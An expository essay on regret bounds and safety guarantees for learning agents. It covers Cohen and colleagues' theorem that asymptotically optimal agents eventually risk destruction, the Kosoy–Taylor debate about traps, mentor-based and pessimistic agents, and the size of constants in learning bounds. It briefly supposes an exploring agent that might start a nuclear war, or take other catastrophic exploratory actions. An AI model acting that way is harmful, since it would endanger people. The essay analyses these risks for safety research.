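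Leike defines a recoverable environment by comparing two agents. One follows the worst possible policy for t turns and then switches to the best one, while the other follows the best one all along. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from that point on tends to zero as t grows. In such an environment, an agent whose expected gap tends to zero also has sublinear regret, provided that discounts fall steadily and the horizon grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

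Recoverability requires more than the ability to get back from every mistake. Suppose recovery takes 100 turns without reward, and the agent discounts by 1% a turn. Those turns account for 63% of the value of its future, however late the mistake happens, so the environment isn't recoverable for this agent. The loss tends to zero only if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time, so that 100 turns become a negligible part of its horizon.

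Even when every mistake can be undone, becoming optimal can be expensive. In one of Leike's examples, adapted here, there are 1,001 levers. The first pays 99.9 cents, one of the others pays a dollar, and the remaining 999 pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts by 1% a turn always pulls the first lever, and over 1,000 turns it loses a dollar compared with someone who knew the right lever. Thompson sampling repeatedly guesses which lever pays the dollar and tries it. On average it tries about half of them before finding the right one, which loses about $500 over the same period. After that it earns an extra tenth of a cent a turn, but it needs about another half million turns to make up the difference.

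### Why curiosity is dangerous

If some of those levers were fatal, an asymptotically optimal agent would still have to pull them. Cohen and colleagues prove roughly this in their 2020 paper. Their theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. Then for any event, with probability 1, the event eventually happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state incapacitated, because any agent with normal powers in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

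The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has jumped off a certain roof nine times and will never do it again, although it often passes the roof. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but grants it heaven after the tenth jump. The agent can't rule this environment out without making that jump. If it were in that environment, it would never reach heaven, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on without end.

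If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 459 jumps is at most about 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never find out. He writes that this was when he first realized, without knowing the term, that he could not be asymptotically optimal.

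The dogmatic prior reverses the theorem's mechanism, relying on a hell that the agent can't rule out without risking it instead of a heaven that the agent can't rule out without trying for it. A Bayesian agent can give both possibilities a small weight and act without testing either, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to try for every such heaven, no matter how unlikely it is.

A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when a danger is available during a fixed share of their turns. Leike and Hutter had already noticed that one such agent must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. For Inq, Thompson sampling and the agent Leike and Hutter discussed, Cohen and colleagues can drop the assumption that there is no heaven.

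However, the result depends on how "accessible" and "incapacitated" are defined. An event is accessible only if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If people keep adding safeguards, so that the chance of destruction per attempt falls towards zero, destruction becomes inaccessible in this sense, and an agent that is merely well protected counts as incapacitated.

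The theorem is also a limit result, so it doesn't bound when the disaster occurs. An agent could copy a cautious human for its first trillion turns, begin to explore afterwards, and still be asymptotically optimal. This makes the theorem weaker as a prediction about real systems, but it doesn't justify relying on asymptotic optimality, since the agent's safety during those trillion turns comes entirely from the human it copies.

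### Which traps should a theory assume away?

Kosoy addresses the problem of the two worlds by assuming that the true environment belongs to a narrower class. After she published her agenda in 2018, she and Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in the comments whether this assumption is reasonable.

Kosoy argued that no algorithm can do well in every environment, so a theory that explains why intelligence works has to assume something about the world. She suggested that knowledge might build up in layers, with evolution exploring first, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and perhaps eventually AI. Each learner is more powerful than the one before and inherits its knowledge. The theory would assume that each layer teaches enough to make exploration in the next one reasonably safe. As evidence, she pointed out that billions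 of years of evolution had never produced a gene that destroyed all life.

Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of humans die would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and nobody can learn to do it by trial and error. She also raised a problem for methods like Thompson sampling. If an agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, it will act on that hypothesis in 5% of its learning periods. If its beliefs didn't change, it would more likely than not start a war within 14 periods.

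Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. It would mostly act on the more likely anti-war hypothesis, so if war were beneficial, it would be losing value quickly. She suggested that this argument might be made precise, but did not present it as a theorem. She also agreed that optimality as time goes to infinity gives up most of the value at stake. Her guarantees count every loss from the first turn, so an agent that falls into a trap fails them. To get these guarantees, however, she has to exclude at least one of the two worlds from the class.

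Taylor didn't want to exclude either. She proposed giving up on optimality across a class of environments and instead maximizing expected utility under a well-chosen prior, as AIXI does. She wrote that asymptotic optimality suits bounded optimization problems but "can't apply to civilization-level steering problems".

Kosoy resisted this for two reasons. First, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy seems computationally feasible for some classes without traps but not in general, though she had no proof of this. Second, a Bayes-optimal agent does well only on average over its prior, which doesn't explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world. An agent with a simple prior might think it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell, and then it would never raise the arm and learn that it doesn't. She called this "Bayesian paranoia", and it is the same problem as the dogmatic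 prior. Taylor answered that evolution had selected, from many priors, the ones that worked in our universe. But Taylor came to accept that this explains only why animals have good priors, and not why there is a simple prior that suits our universe.

Taylor also listed features of our world that make many traps avoidable, such as physical laws that are the same everywhere and effects that usually stay local and fade. Kosoy summarized several of these as the claim that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it. This may well be true, but a very capable AI system would apply a great deal of optimization power, so the claim is least reassuring in the case where people most want a guarantee. Taylor's objection therefore seems right as a warning about deployment, because a regret bound that assumes there are no unforeseeable traps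 doesn't show that a system is safe in a world that may contain them. The bound may still be useful as a theory of learning, which was Kosoy's main purpose. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) reports new results and research directions, but says that the spirit of the programme has stayed similar.

### Finite guarantees for cautious agents

Michael Cohen, who was lead author on the two papers about asymptotically optimal agents, argued in a 2019 post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, that eventual safety is the most anyone can prove. Even if an agent correctly learns what people want from what it observes, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they will write exactly that sequence. Nobody can therefore prove that the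 agent is safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1, though the errors should average out in the long run.

The argument is correct, but it rules out only guarantees that allow no chance of failure. If the fatal sequence needs 1,000 particular bits to flip, and each flips independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance of all of them flipping is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. A theorem can allow for this and still guarantee that the agent is safe for its entire lifetime with probability at least 1 − δ, even if δ is one in a trillion. This kind of guarantee falls between certain safety and eventual safety, and several theorists have pursued it.

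Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. It does so more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that the agent's horizon stays bounded. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone we trust not to cause the disaster in question. This removes the danger from deliberate exploration, but Mentee could still cause a disaster by mistake, because when it acts for itself it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, and early on these might be wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

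Kosoy's work on the same problem gives a finite bound. Her agent takes an action in a given situation only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some positive probability of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite however long it runs. As Cohen and colleagues point out, this result requires a world with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. The method also relies on situations recurring. If the mentor chooses the best action 1% of the time, the agent needs to watch an average of 100 visits to a state to see that action. In a world that never returns to the same state, the agent would never be allowed to act on its own.

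Cohen and Hutter replaced this rule with pessimism in another 2020 paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps just enough of its most probable models of the world for their total probability to reach a chosen level β. It judges each plan by the worst expected reward under any of these models, and it sometimes defers to a mentor. If β is close enough to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before, and the designers don't have to list the events they fear.

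The guarantee depends on having a rich enough set of models. Roughly, for each kind of event, the set must include a twin of the true environment that gives no reward once the event has occurred. Until then, no data can distinguish the twin from the truth, so its probability relative to the truth doesn't change. The dogmatic prior works the same way, but here the effect is useful, because an agent that can't rule out losing all future reward avoids actions nobody has tried.

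The result about Bayesian updating that underlies Bengio and colleagues' explicit bound also applies to the twin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the twin keeps at least δ times its starting probability until the event occurs. To be sure of keeping the twin when it starts at 2⁻³⁰ and δ is 1%, the agent must be so pessimistic that the models it discards have a total probability below about 9 × 10⁻¹². An agent that keeps so many models will find something wrong with most plans and will rely heavily on its mentor at first. The agent is safe from the first turn, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. But this second result is a limit theorem, so nobody knows how long the agent will take to become useful.

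Unlike the pessimistic agent, the Bayesian verifier of Bengio and colleagues, which blocks an action if a plausible enough theory predicts harm, needs a definition of harm but no mentor. Both need the truth to be among their theories from the start. The verifier also bounds the risk of each action separately. If it allows each action a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, a system that takes a million such actions could have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about one in a hundred million per action, and the verifier would then block many more harmless actions.

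## How large the constants are

A finite bound is no help if applying it requires more time or data than anyone has. For some theorems, but not all, large constants come from crude proofs and would shrink if somebody worked on them. Theorists who leave constants out of their bounds can argue that this is usually the case, but checking it for a given theorem requires putting numbers in.

### Solomonoff's predictor

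Solomonoff's ideal predictor has one of the best-looking bounds in learning theory. It gives a probability for the next bit of a sequence by averaging the forecasts of all computable sources, with weights like AIXI's. Its error on each bit is the difference between its probability and the true one. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a theorem which implies that, over a whole infinite sequence from a source of Kolmogorov complexity K,

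expected total of the squared errors ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

Suppose the shortest program for the true source is 10,000 bits long, a little over a kilobyte. The bound is then about 3,466. Every prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is below 347,000. The chance of more than 35 million is at most 1%. The formula has no hidden constants, but it doesn't limit when the errors occur. A source can produce only zeros for a trillion steps before its output changes, and "a trillion" takes very few bits to describe.

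But nobody can run the predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and then outputs the less likely one. The predictor is off by at least 0.5 every time, so its total squared error grows by at least 0.25 per step. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long, this program is only slightly longer, and the predictor's total squared error passes 3,466 after about 14,000 steps. Therefore, no computable predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's bound for every computable source.

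Putnam's argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor because the predictor is only limit computable, as Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. A computer can only approximate its probabilities, and Sterkenburg points out that a user would have to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

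The complexity K is also uncomputable. A program for the source gives an upper bound on K, but anyone who has that program could use it to predict and wouldn't need Solomonoff induction.

K also depends on the universal machine. If two machines are fixed in advance, their values of K differ by at most a constant, which is why the choice is usually treated as unimportant. But the order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did for the coin. If the object is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference "can be literally anything", in Sterkenburg's words. One machine might have our source built in as a one-bit program, which makes the bound 0.35. Another might require a million bits of padding before it, which makes the bound about 350,000. Each bound is true for the predictor based on that machine. Until somebody fixes a machine and has some reason to think the real source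 has a short program on it, the figure of 3,466 is only an illustration.

### The fastest algorithm for every problem

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single method that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. The method starts from a specification, such as a correct but slow program, and does three things in parallel:

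- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for one that some program p always gives the right answer within a time limit t_p.
- It spends another 10% calculating what these time limits come to for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, in bursts that double in length.

For every input x, and every p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

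5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. In 2002 nobody knew whether some program could do it in a multiple of n² × log n steps. If one exists and has a proof, Hutter's method already matches it on large enough matrices, to within a factor of about 5, without anyone having to discover the program first.

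The additive constant c_p is 40 × 2^(ℓ+1) × O(ℓ²), where ℓ is the length of the proof in bits. Even if we take O(ℓ²) to be just ℓ², a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could complete c_p steps within a year only for proofs of up to 66 bits, or eight characters. For a proof of about 60 characters, c_p is around 2⁵⁰⁰. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose group Hutter was working, remarked in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe". A real proof that a program is correct and fast would probably run to thousands of characters.

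Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and warns against big-O notation, in which 10⁴² is O(1). He also shows how to bring the factor of 5 down towards 4 by giving more time to running programs and less to the searches, which makes c_p and d_p larger. So a theorem with a smaller factor can describe an algorithm that is slower at every practical input size. The time-limited version of AIXI in Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has a similar problem, since considering programs of up to 100 bits multiplies its running time by 2¹⁰⁰.

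A sharper analysis would not make c_p much smaller, because the method actually goes through the proofs one by one. An AI prover searches far more selectively and might find the same proof in an afternoon, but its search has no comparable guarantee.

### Guessing a password

In one example in Kosoy's agenda, the difficulty comes from the environment itself. An agent types binary digits into a terminal. If it enters the right password, it gets a reward of 1 per turn for as long as it chooses. If it enters a wrong one, the terminal clears and the agent starts again. There are no traps, and if the password has 40 digits, an agent that knows it can get from any situation to any other in fewer than 80 turns. The environment takes little more than 40 bits to describe, because everything except the password is a few simple rules.

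A password of 40 binary digits has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A wrong attempt rules out only that one guess, so no strategy beats trying the possibilities one after another. On average that takes 550 billion attempts of 40 turns each, or about eight months at a million turns a second. With 60 digits, it takes about 1.1 million years at the same speed.

Kosoy uses the game to show that an environment with a short description can still be hard to learn. Regret can't in general be bounded by a power of the description length, times a power of the time needed to get around the environment, times a power of T with exponent below 1. For example, 40 × 80 × √T is 3.2 billion after a trillion turns, but by then the agent has had only a 2.3% chance of finding the password and has lost nearly a trillion. With larger powers, the bound still fails for longer passwords.

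### A hundred states and ten actions

The password game is a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action determine how likely each outcome is. With 40 digits, it has about a trillion states. Learning is much easier when there are few enough states to list, and for that case *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives a bound with every constant written out.

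The UCRL2 algorithm works by optimism. It keeps track of which environments are plausible given its data, picks the one that offers the most reward, and follows the best policy for it. If the agent gets the reward it expected, it has lost little, and if not, the new data are evidence against that environment. UCRL2 chooses an environment and policy again whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last choice.

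Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter D is the average time needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, by the best route. A trap makes D infinite, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Otherwise, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

For a ten-by-ten grid with ten actions in each square, a diameter of 10 and a failure chance of 5%, the bound on regret is larger than T for about the first 3.4 × 10¹¹ steps. It is vacuous until then, because regret can't exceed T. That many steps take four days at a million steps a second and almost 11,000 years at one step a second. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.01 takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 143 years at a million steps a second.

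This seems far too many for such a small world. The grid has only 1,000 combinations of square and action. An agent could try each one ten thousand times in about a hundred million steps, even if it walked ten steps before each try.

### A constant of two million

A theorem from September 2026 has a better rate and a larger constant. Imagine an assistant that recommends one item from a list each day and then sees which item its user would have chosen. Each item has d features, and the user values it by a weighted sum of them, with weights that the assistant doesn't know. The problem is called online inverse linear optimization. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, scales the weights and features so that one recommendation can lose at most 2, and proves that the total expected regret never exceeds

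2²¹ × √d

however long the assistant runs. The constant is about 2.1 million. With 100 features the bound is about 21 million, so it is vacuous for the first ten million days.

A much cruder method has a better guarantee for a very long time. Each day, the assistant subtracts the features of its recommendation from those of the user's choice and adds the difference to a running total. It uses this total as the weights for scoring items, and recommends the item with the highest score. Because the user's choice never scores higher than the recommendation, each new difference raises the squared length of the total by at most 4. After T days the total is therefore at most 2√T long, and the regret can't exceed that length. This bound keeps growing while Sakaue's is constant, but with 100 features 2√T is smaller for the first 1.1 × 10¹⁴ days, or 300 billion years.

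Sakaue writes that the constant collects the estimates made in the proof and "is not optimized". Lean has verified the theorem, assuming some standard results, but this doesn't show that the constant is small.

Other researchers have improved nearly everything else. Sakaue's algorithm may need (dT)^(O(d)) optimizations per round, which would be around 10⁸⁰⁰ for 100 features and a million rounds even if the hidden constant were 1. Shortly before Sakaue's result, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, had achieved regret of O(d) with one optimization and about d² further operations per round. In October, Woodruff (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, reached O(√d) with a polynomial-time algorithm. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*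 (2026) gave a bound, up to an unstated constant, for users who don't always choose their best option. These researchers compete on rates, running times and assumptions, so a better constant would count for little.

### Bounds for neural networks

In the study of neural networks, people have competed on the numbers themselves. A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained system does on new examples than on the examples it learned from. In its simplest form, the accuracy on new examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the accuracy on the m training examples minus

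√((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the trained system in a code chosen beforehand. The formula comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every possible system at once, with a smaller share of the failure chance for systems that have longer descriptions.

A language model with four billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 64 billion bits to describe. With 456,285 training examples, the penalty is about 220, and a penalty of 1 already makes the bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that even a short prompt can be too complex if there is little data. By the same formula, using 100 examples to pick the best 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a penalty just above 1.

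In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They let the weights vary randomly around their trained values. A network that stays accurate under this variation doesn't need precisely specified weights, which lowers the penalty. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed networks to get non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, a large image collection. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

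A non-vacuous bound can still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the error of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.84 bits per token. The measured error is 7.37 bits, and random guessing gives 15.62. The model predicts about as well as someone guessing among 165 equally likely tokens, but the theorem guarantees only that it does as well as someone guessing among 29,000. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

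Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to measured performance. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database query tasks whose answers a program can check. Their bound penalizes only the change made to the original model, so they made this change very small. They trained a "teacher" in the ordinary way, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting only a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy, at 95% confidence, was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. By their formula, a penalty of seven points on the 456,285 mathematics problems allows a change of about 5,000 bits, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

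Much of this gain came from changing the model to suit the theorem. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15 points on average, and standard fine-tuning of the same model gave vacuous bounds. The guarantee covers the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. The guarantee also assumes that the original model didn't depend on the problems, which would be false if its earlier training data had included some of them. Nobody has shown that the much larger models companies deploy can be compressed enough for such a guarantee without losing accuracy.

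A builder who only wants a certificate can get one more easily by keeping some problems out of training. With 4,096 held-out problems, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most 1.9 points below the measured one, however many parameters the model has. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about data from a new source, where the bound needs no complexity penalty because nobody used the data to choose the model. The compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why training generalizes than for certifying safety. Each of these guarantees covers only problems drawn from the same source as the examples used to compute it.

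### Loose proofs and hard problems

We can't tell from an upper bound alone whether a large constant comes from the proof or from the problem. We also need a lower bound, which no method can beat in the worst case.

| Problem | Proved upper bound | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error in predicting 10,000 random bits followed by zeros | about 3,466 | 2,500 |
| Average number of attempts to find a 40-digit password | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
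| Total regret in learning preferences over 100 features | 21 million | 10 |
| Steps until the average loss is 0.01, with 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 40 | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ | 90,000 |

Solomonoff's bound is nearly tight. The best prediction for a random bit is 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total squared error, so 10,000 random bits add 2,500. The password bound is exact, so better proofs cannot lower either figure much.

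The gap for preferences is a factor of two million, since Sakaue also shows that every learner can be made to lose at least √d. The last row uses a diameter of 40 because the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T), doesn't apply to smaller diameters at this size. Their upper bound first becomes informative after about 6 × 10¹² steps, when it is about 800,000 times the lower bound. The constants 34 and 0.015 contribute a factor of about 2,300 to this gap, which a comparison of the rates alone would miss. The different dependence on D and S, which such a comparison would show, contributes a factor of 63, and the logarithm contributes less than 6.

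Later work shows that at least part of the gap came from a loose upper bound. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) replaces D × S × √A in the rate with √(D × Γ × S × A) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. If each action on the grid can lead to at most five squares, this divides the regret by 28 and the number of steps needed by 800, provided that the constants and logarithms stay the same. The new rate omits them, so it doesn't show whether they do. A better rate may also hold only after many steps. For tasks that restart every H steps, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves a bound of order √(H × S × A × T), but only once T reaches H³ × S³ × A. With 100 states, 10 actions and a restart every ten steps, that is ten billion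 steps.

When the difficulty is real, a theorist can only change what the theorem guarantees or assumes. Kosoy proposes dividing the description of an environment into a structured part, such as the rules of the terminal, and a random part, such as the password. She hopes for a bound that grows polynomially in the structured part and exponentially only in the random part. Such a bound could guarantee that an agent quickly learns to use the terminal, though it would guarantee almost nothing about how soon the agent guesses a stranger's password.

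## Robust bandits: from a rate to an efficient algorithm

A robust bandit also separates what a learner can learn from what it can't. Each hypothesis describes part of the environment and leaves the rest open, as in infra-Bayesianism. Since 2024, Kosoy and two co-authors have strengthened the guarantees for such problems, first with a rate and later with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

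### An example with traffic lights

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road are constant, but the program knows neither figure. It also has no model of how people choose between the beach and the cinema. Their choice might depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

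Suppose that 1,000 people drive to the beach or the cinema each day, 500 use the crossing road, and every light has a one-minute cycle. If leisure drivers face a red light for r seconds of each minute, they wait r²/120 seconds on average, because a fraction r/60 of them meet the red light and wait for half its length on average. Drivers on the crossing road wait an average of (60 − r)²/120 seconds at each junction. If r is 30 at both junctions, the total waiting time is 15,000 seconds a day, however many people choose the beach, and every other setting gives a longer total wait in its worst case.

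On each round of a robust bandit, the learner picks an option x. The true hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions over outcomes for that option, and an adversary picks one of them, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. The learner then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and gets a reward r(x, y), which it can calculate. Regret has the same formula as before, but V* is now the highest expected reward that any option guarantees, whichever allowed distribution the adversary picks.

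In the example, V* is −15,000. A program that wrongly estimated that 2,000 people used the crossing road would hold leisure drivers at red for 48 seconds. The total wait would be 20,400 seconds, so its regret would grow by 5,400 a day until it learned the right figure. Regret here doesn't include savings that were possible only with hindsight. If everyone happened to go to the beach, for instance, the city could have cut the total to about 10,000 seconds by favouring the beach road at one junction and the crossing road at the other.

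### Rates without efficient algorithms

Kosoy's 2024 result covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 1,000". The algorithm is optimistic, like UCRL2. It picks the remaining hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and repeats that hypothesis's best option until the average outcome rules out a sizeable part of the others. Regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many options. But Kosoy writes that the analysis "ignored computational complexity", and the general bound has an unstated constant inside an exponential, so its value can't be calculated.

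The restriction to equations matters because people worried about safety might prefer inequalities, such as "the chance of an accident is at most 1%", and these can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that approach single inequalities about outcomes in a D-dimensional ball. In the limit, regret must grow at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 the exponent is 0.9, and halving the average regret then takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

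*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) treats a far wider range of problems. The theory uses a number that measures how much regret a hypothesis can cause while its predictions stay close to the learner's. If this number shrinks like some power of the prediction error, and the learner has a good enough way of predicting, regret grows like Tᵖ for some p below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

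The predictions come from a market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With finitely many bettors, this argument gives an explicit bound instead of a limit. For a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the squared prediction errors, under the paper's measure of distance, add up to at most about 19 over any number of rounds.

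Appel and Kosoy also point out that low regret under every hypothesis requires more than caution. If the class includes the hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach, and that hypothesis is true, the traffic program must learn to get close to 10,000 seconds.

For Kosoy's linear problems, the new theory makes regret proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. For tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, it improves the earlier rate of T^(2/3) to √T, where T is now the number of restarts. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound for 100 states and ten actions is smaller than the earlier one only after about 10¹⁵ restarts. The paper doesn't address computational efficiency, and a market with one bettor per hypothesis is infeasible when there are too many hypotheses to list.

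### Learning in blocks

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case of the linear problem. In this case, options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and the balls can have any dimension. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option to the average outcome.

We can write an option and an average outcome together as one point, (1, x, y). The points that the true hypothesis allows all lie in a flat subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. The learner doesn't have to find the whole subspace, since directions that the adversary never uses do no harm. It records what it has found as an ellipsoid, which starts out tiny, and it works in blocks of n rounds:

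1. For each option, the learner treats an average outcome as possible if the corresponding point lies in the ellipsoid. If some option has no possible outcomes, the learner chooses that option. Otherwise it chooses the option with the best worst case.
2. It plays this option n times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the point for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

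When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the block has earned at least the worst case that the learner had calculated. That worst case can't be far below V*, because the ellipsoid stays within about 1/√n of the true subspace, so the block loses at most about 1/√n per round. When the average falls outside, the block may have lost much more, but each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2, which limits the number of such blocks to a multiple of log n. The total regret is roughly n × log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes it grow like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

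This method wastes time on options that disappoint at once, because it plays them for the whole block anyway. The second algorithm recalculates the average outcome after every round and can end a block at any time. It also replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty. Let p(x, y) measure how far a point lies from what the learner has already seen. The learner gives each option the score

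the minimum over all outcomes y of r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y)

and plays the option with the highest score. It ends the block when the number of rounds in the block times p, calculated for the average outcome, reaches 1. A very surprising option may last only a few rounds, while one that behaves as expected can continue for the rest of the run. Each block costs about λ, plus about 1/λ per round, and there are only about log T blocks. Setting λ to √T makes the total grow like √T, again apart from logarithms. No algorithm can have a better power of T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require √T.

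Choosing the option is the difficult computation, because the learner has to maximize a minimum over infinitely many outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. The learner therefore meets the strict definition of efficiency that rules out the delaying trick, although they don't give the degree of the polynomial.

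### When the bound becomes informative

The precise theorem has no hidden constants. After rescaling both balls to radius 1, the expected regret of the second algorithm is, apart from a negligible term, at most

4λ(J + 1) + G² × B² × T / (4λ)

- λ is √T, rounded up.
- J is q × log₂(1 + 3T/q), rounded up, and limits the number of completed blocks. Here q is 1 plus the number of coordinates of an option and an outcome together.
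- B² is 1 + 8dJ × ln(2dT²(T + 1)²) and allows for noise, where d is the number of coordinates of an outcome.
- G is √3 × (1 + 1/S) × b and limits the cost of a wrong prediction. Here b measures how strongly the reward depends on the outcome, and S, a number between 0 and 1, is small if the equations allow solutions that barely touch the outcome ball.

In the smallest case, options and outcomes are single numbers between −1 and 1, the reward is the outcome, and S is 1. No learner can lose more than 2 per round, so the bound is vacuous until it falls below 2T, which takes about 13 billion rounds. That is three and a half hours at a million rounds a second, or 36 million years at one round a day, as with the traffic lights. With ten coordinates each for options and outcomes, and S = 0.1, the bound stays vacuous for about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds, or 16,000 years at a million a second.

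The smallest case, with a single outcome coordinate, is easy. Any equation that restricts the outcome fixes its average, and this average changes linearly as the option goes from −1 to 1, so the best option is at one end. A learner can try both ends for a while and keep the better one, as with the two coins earlier, and the same calculation gives a regret of at most about 2.2 × T^(2/3). The table compares this with the polynomial-time versions of the two algorithms.

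| Method, in the smallest case | Rate, apart from logarithms | Rounds until the bound is informative | Rounds until it guarantees an average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try both ends, keep the better | T^(2/3) | fewer than 10 | 10 million |
| Blocks of fixed length | T^(2/3) | 1.7 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
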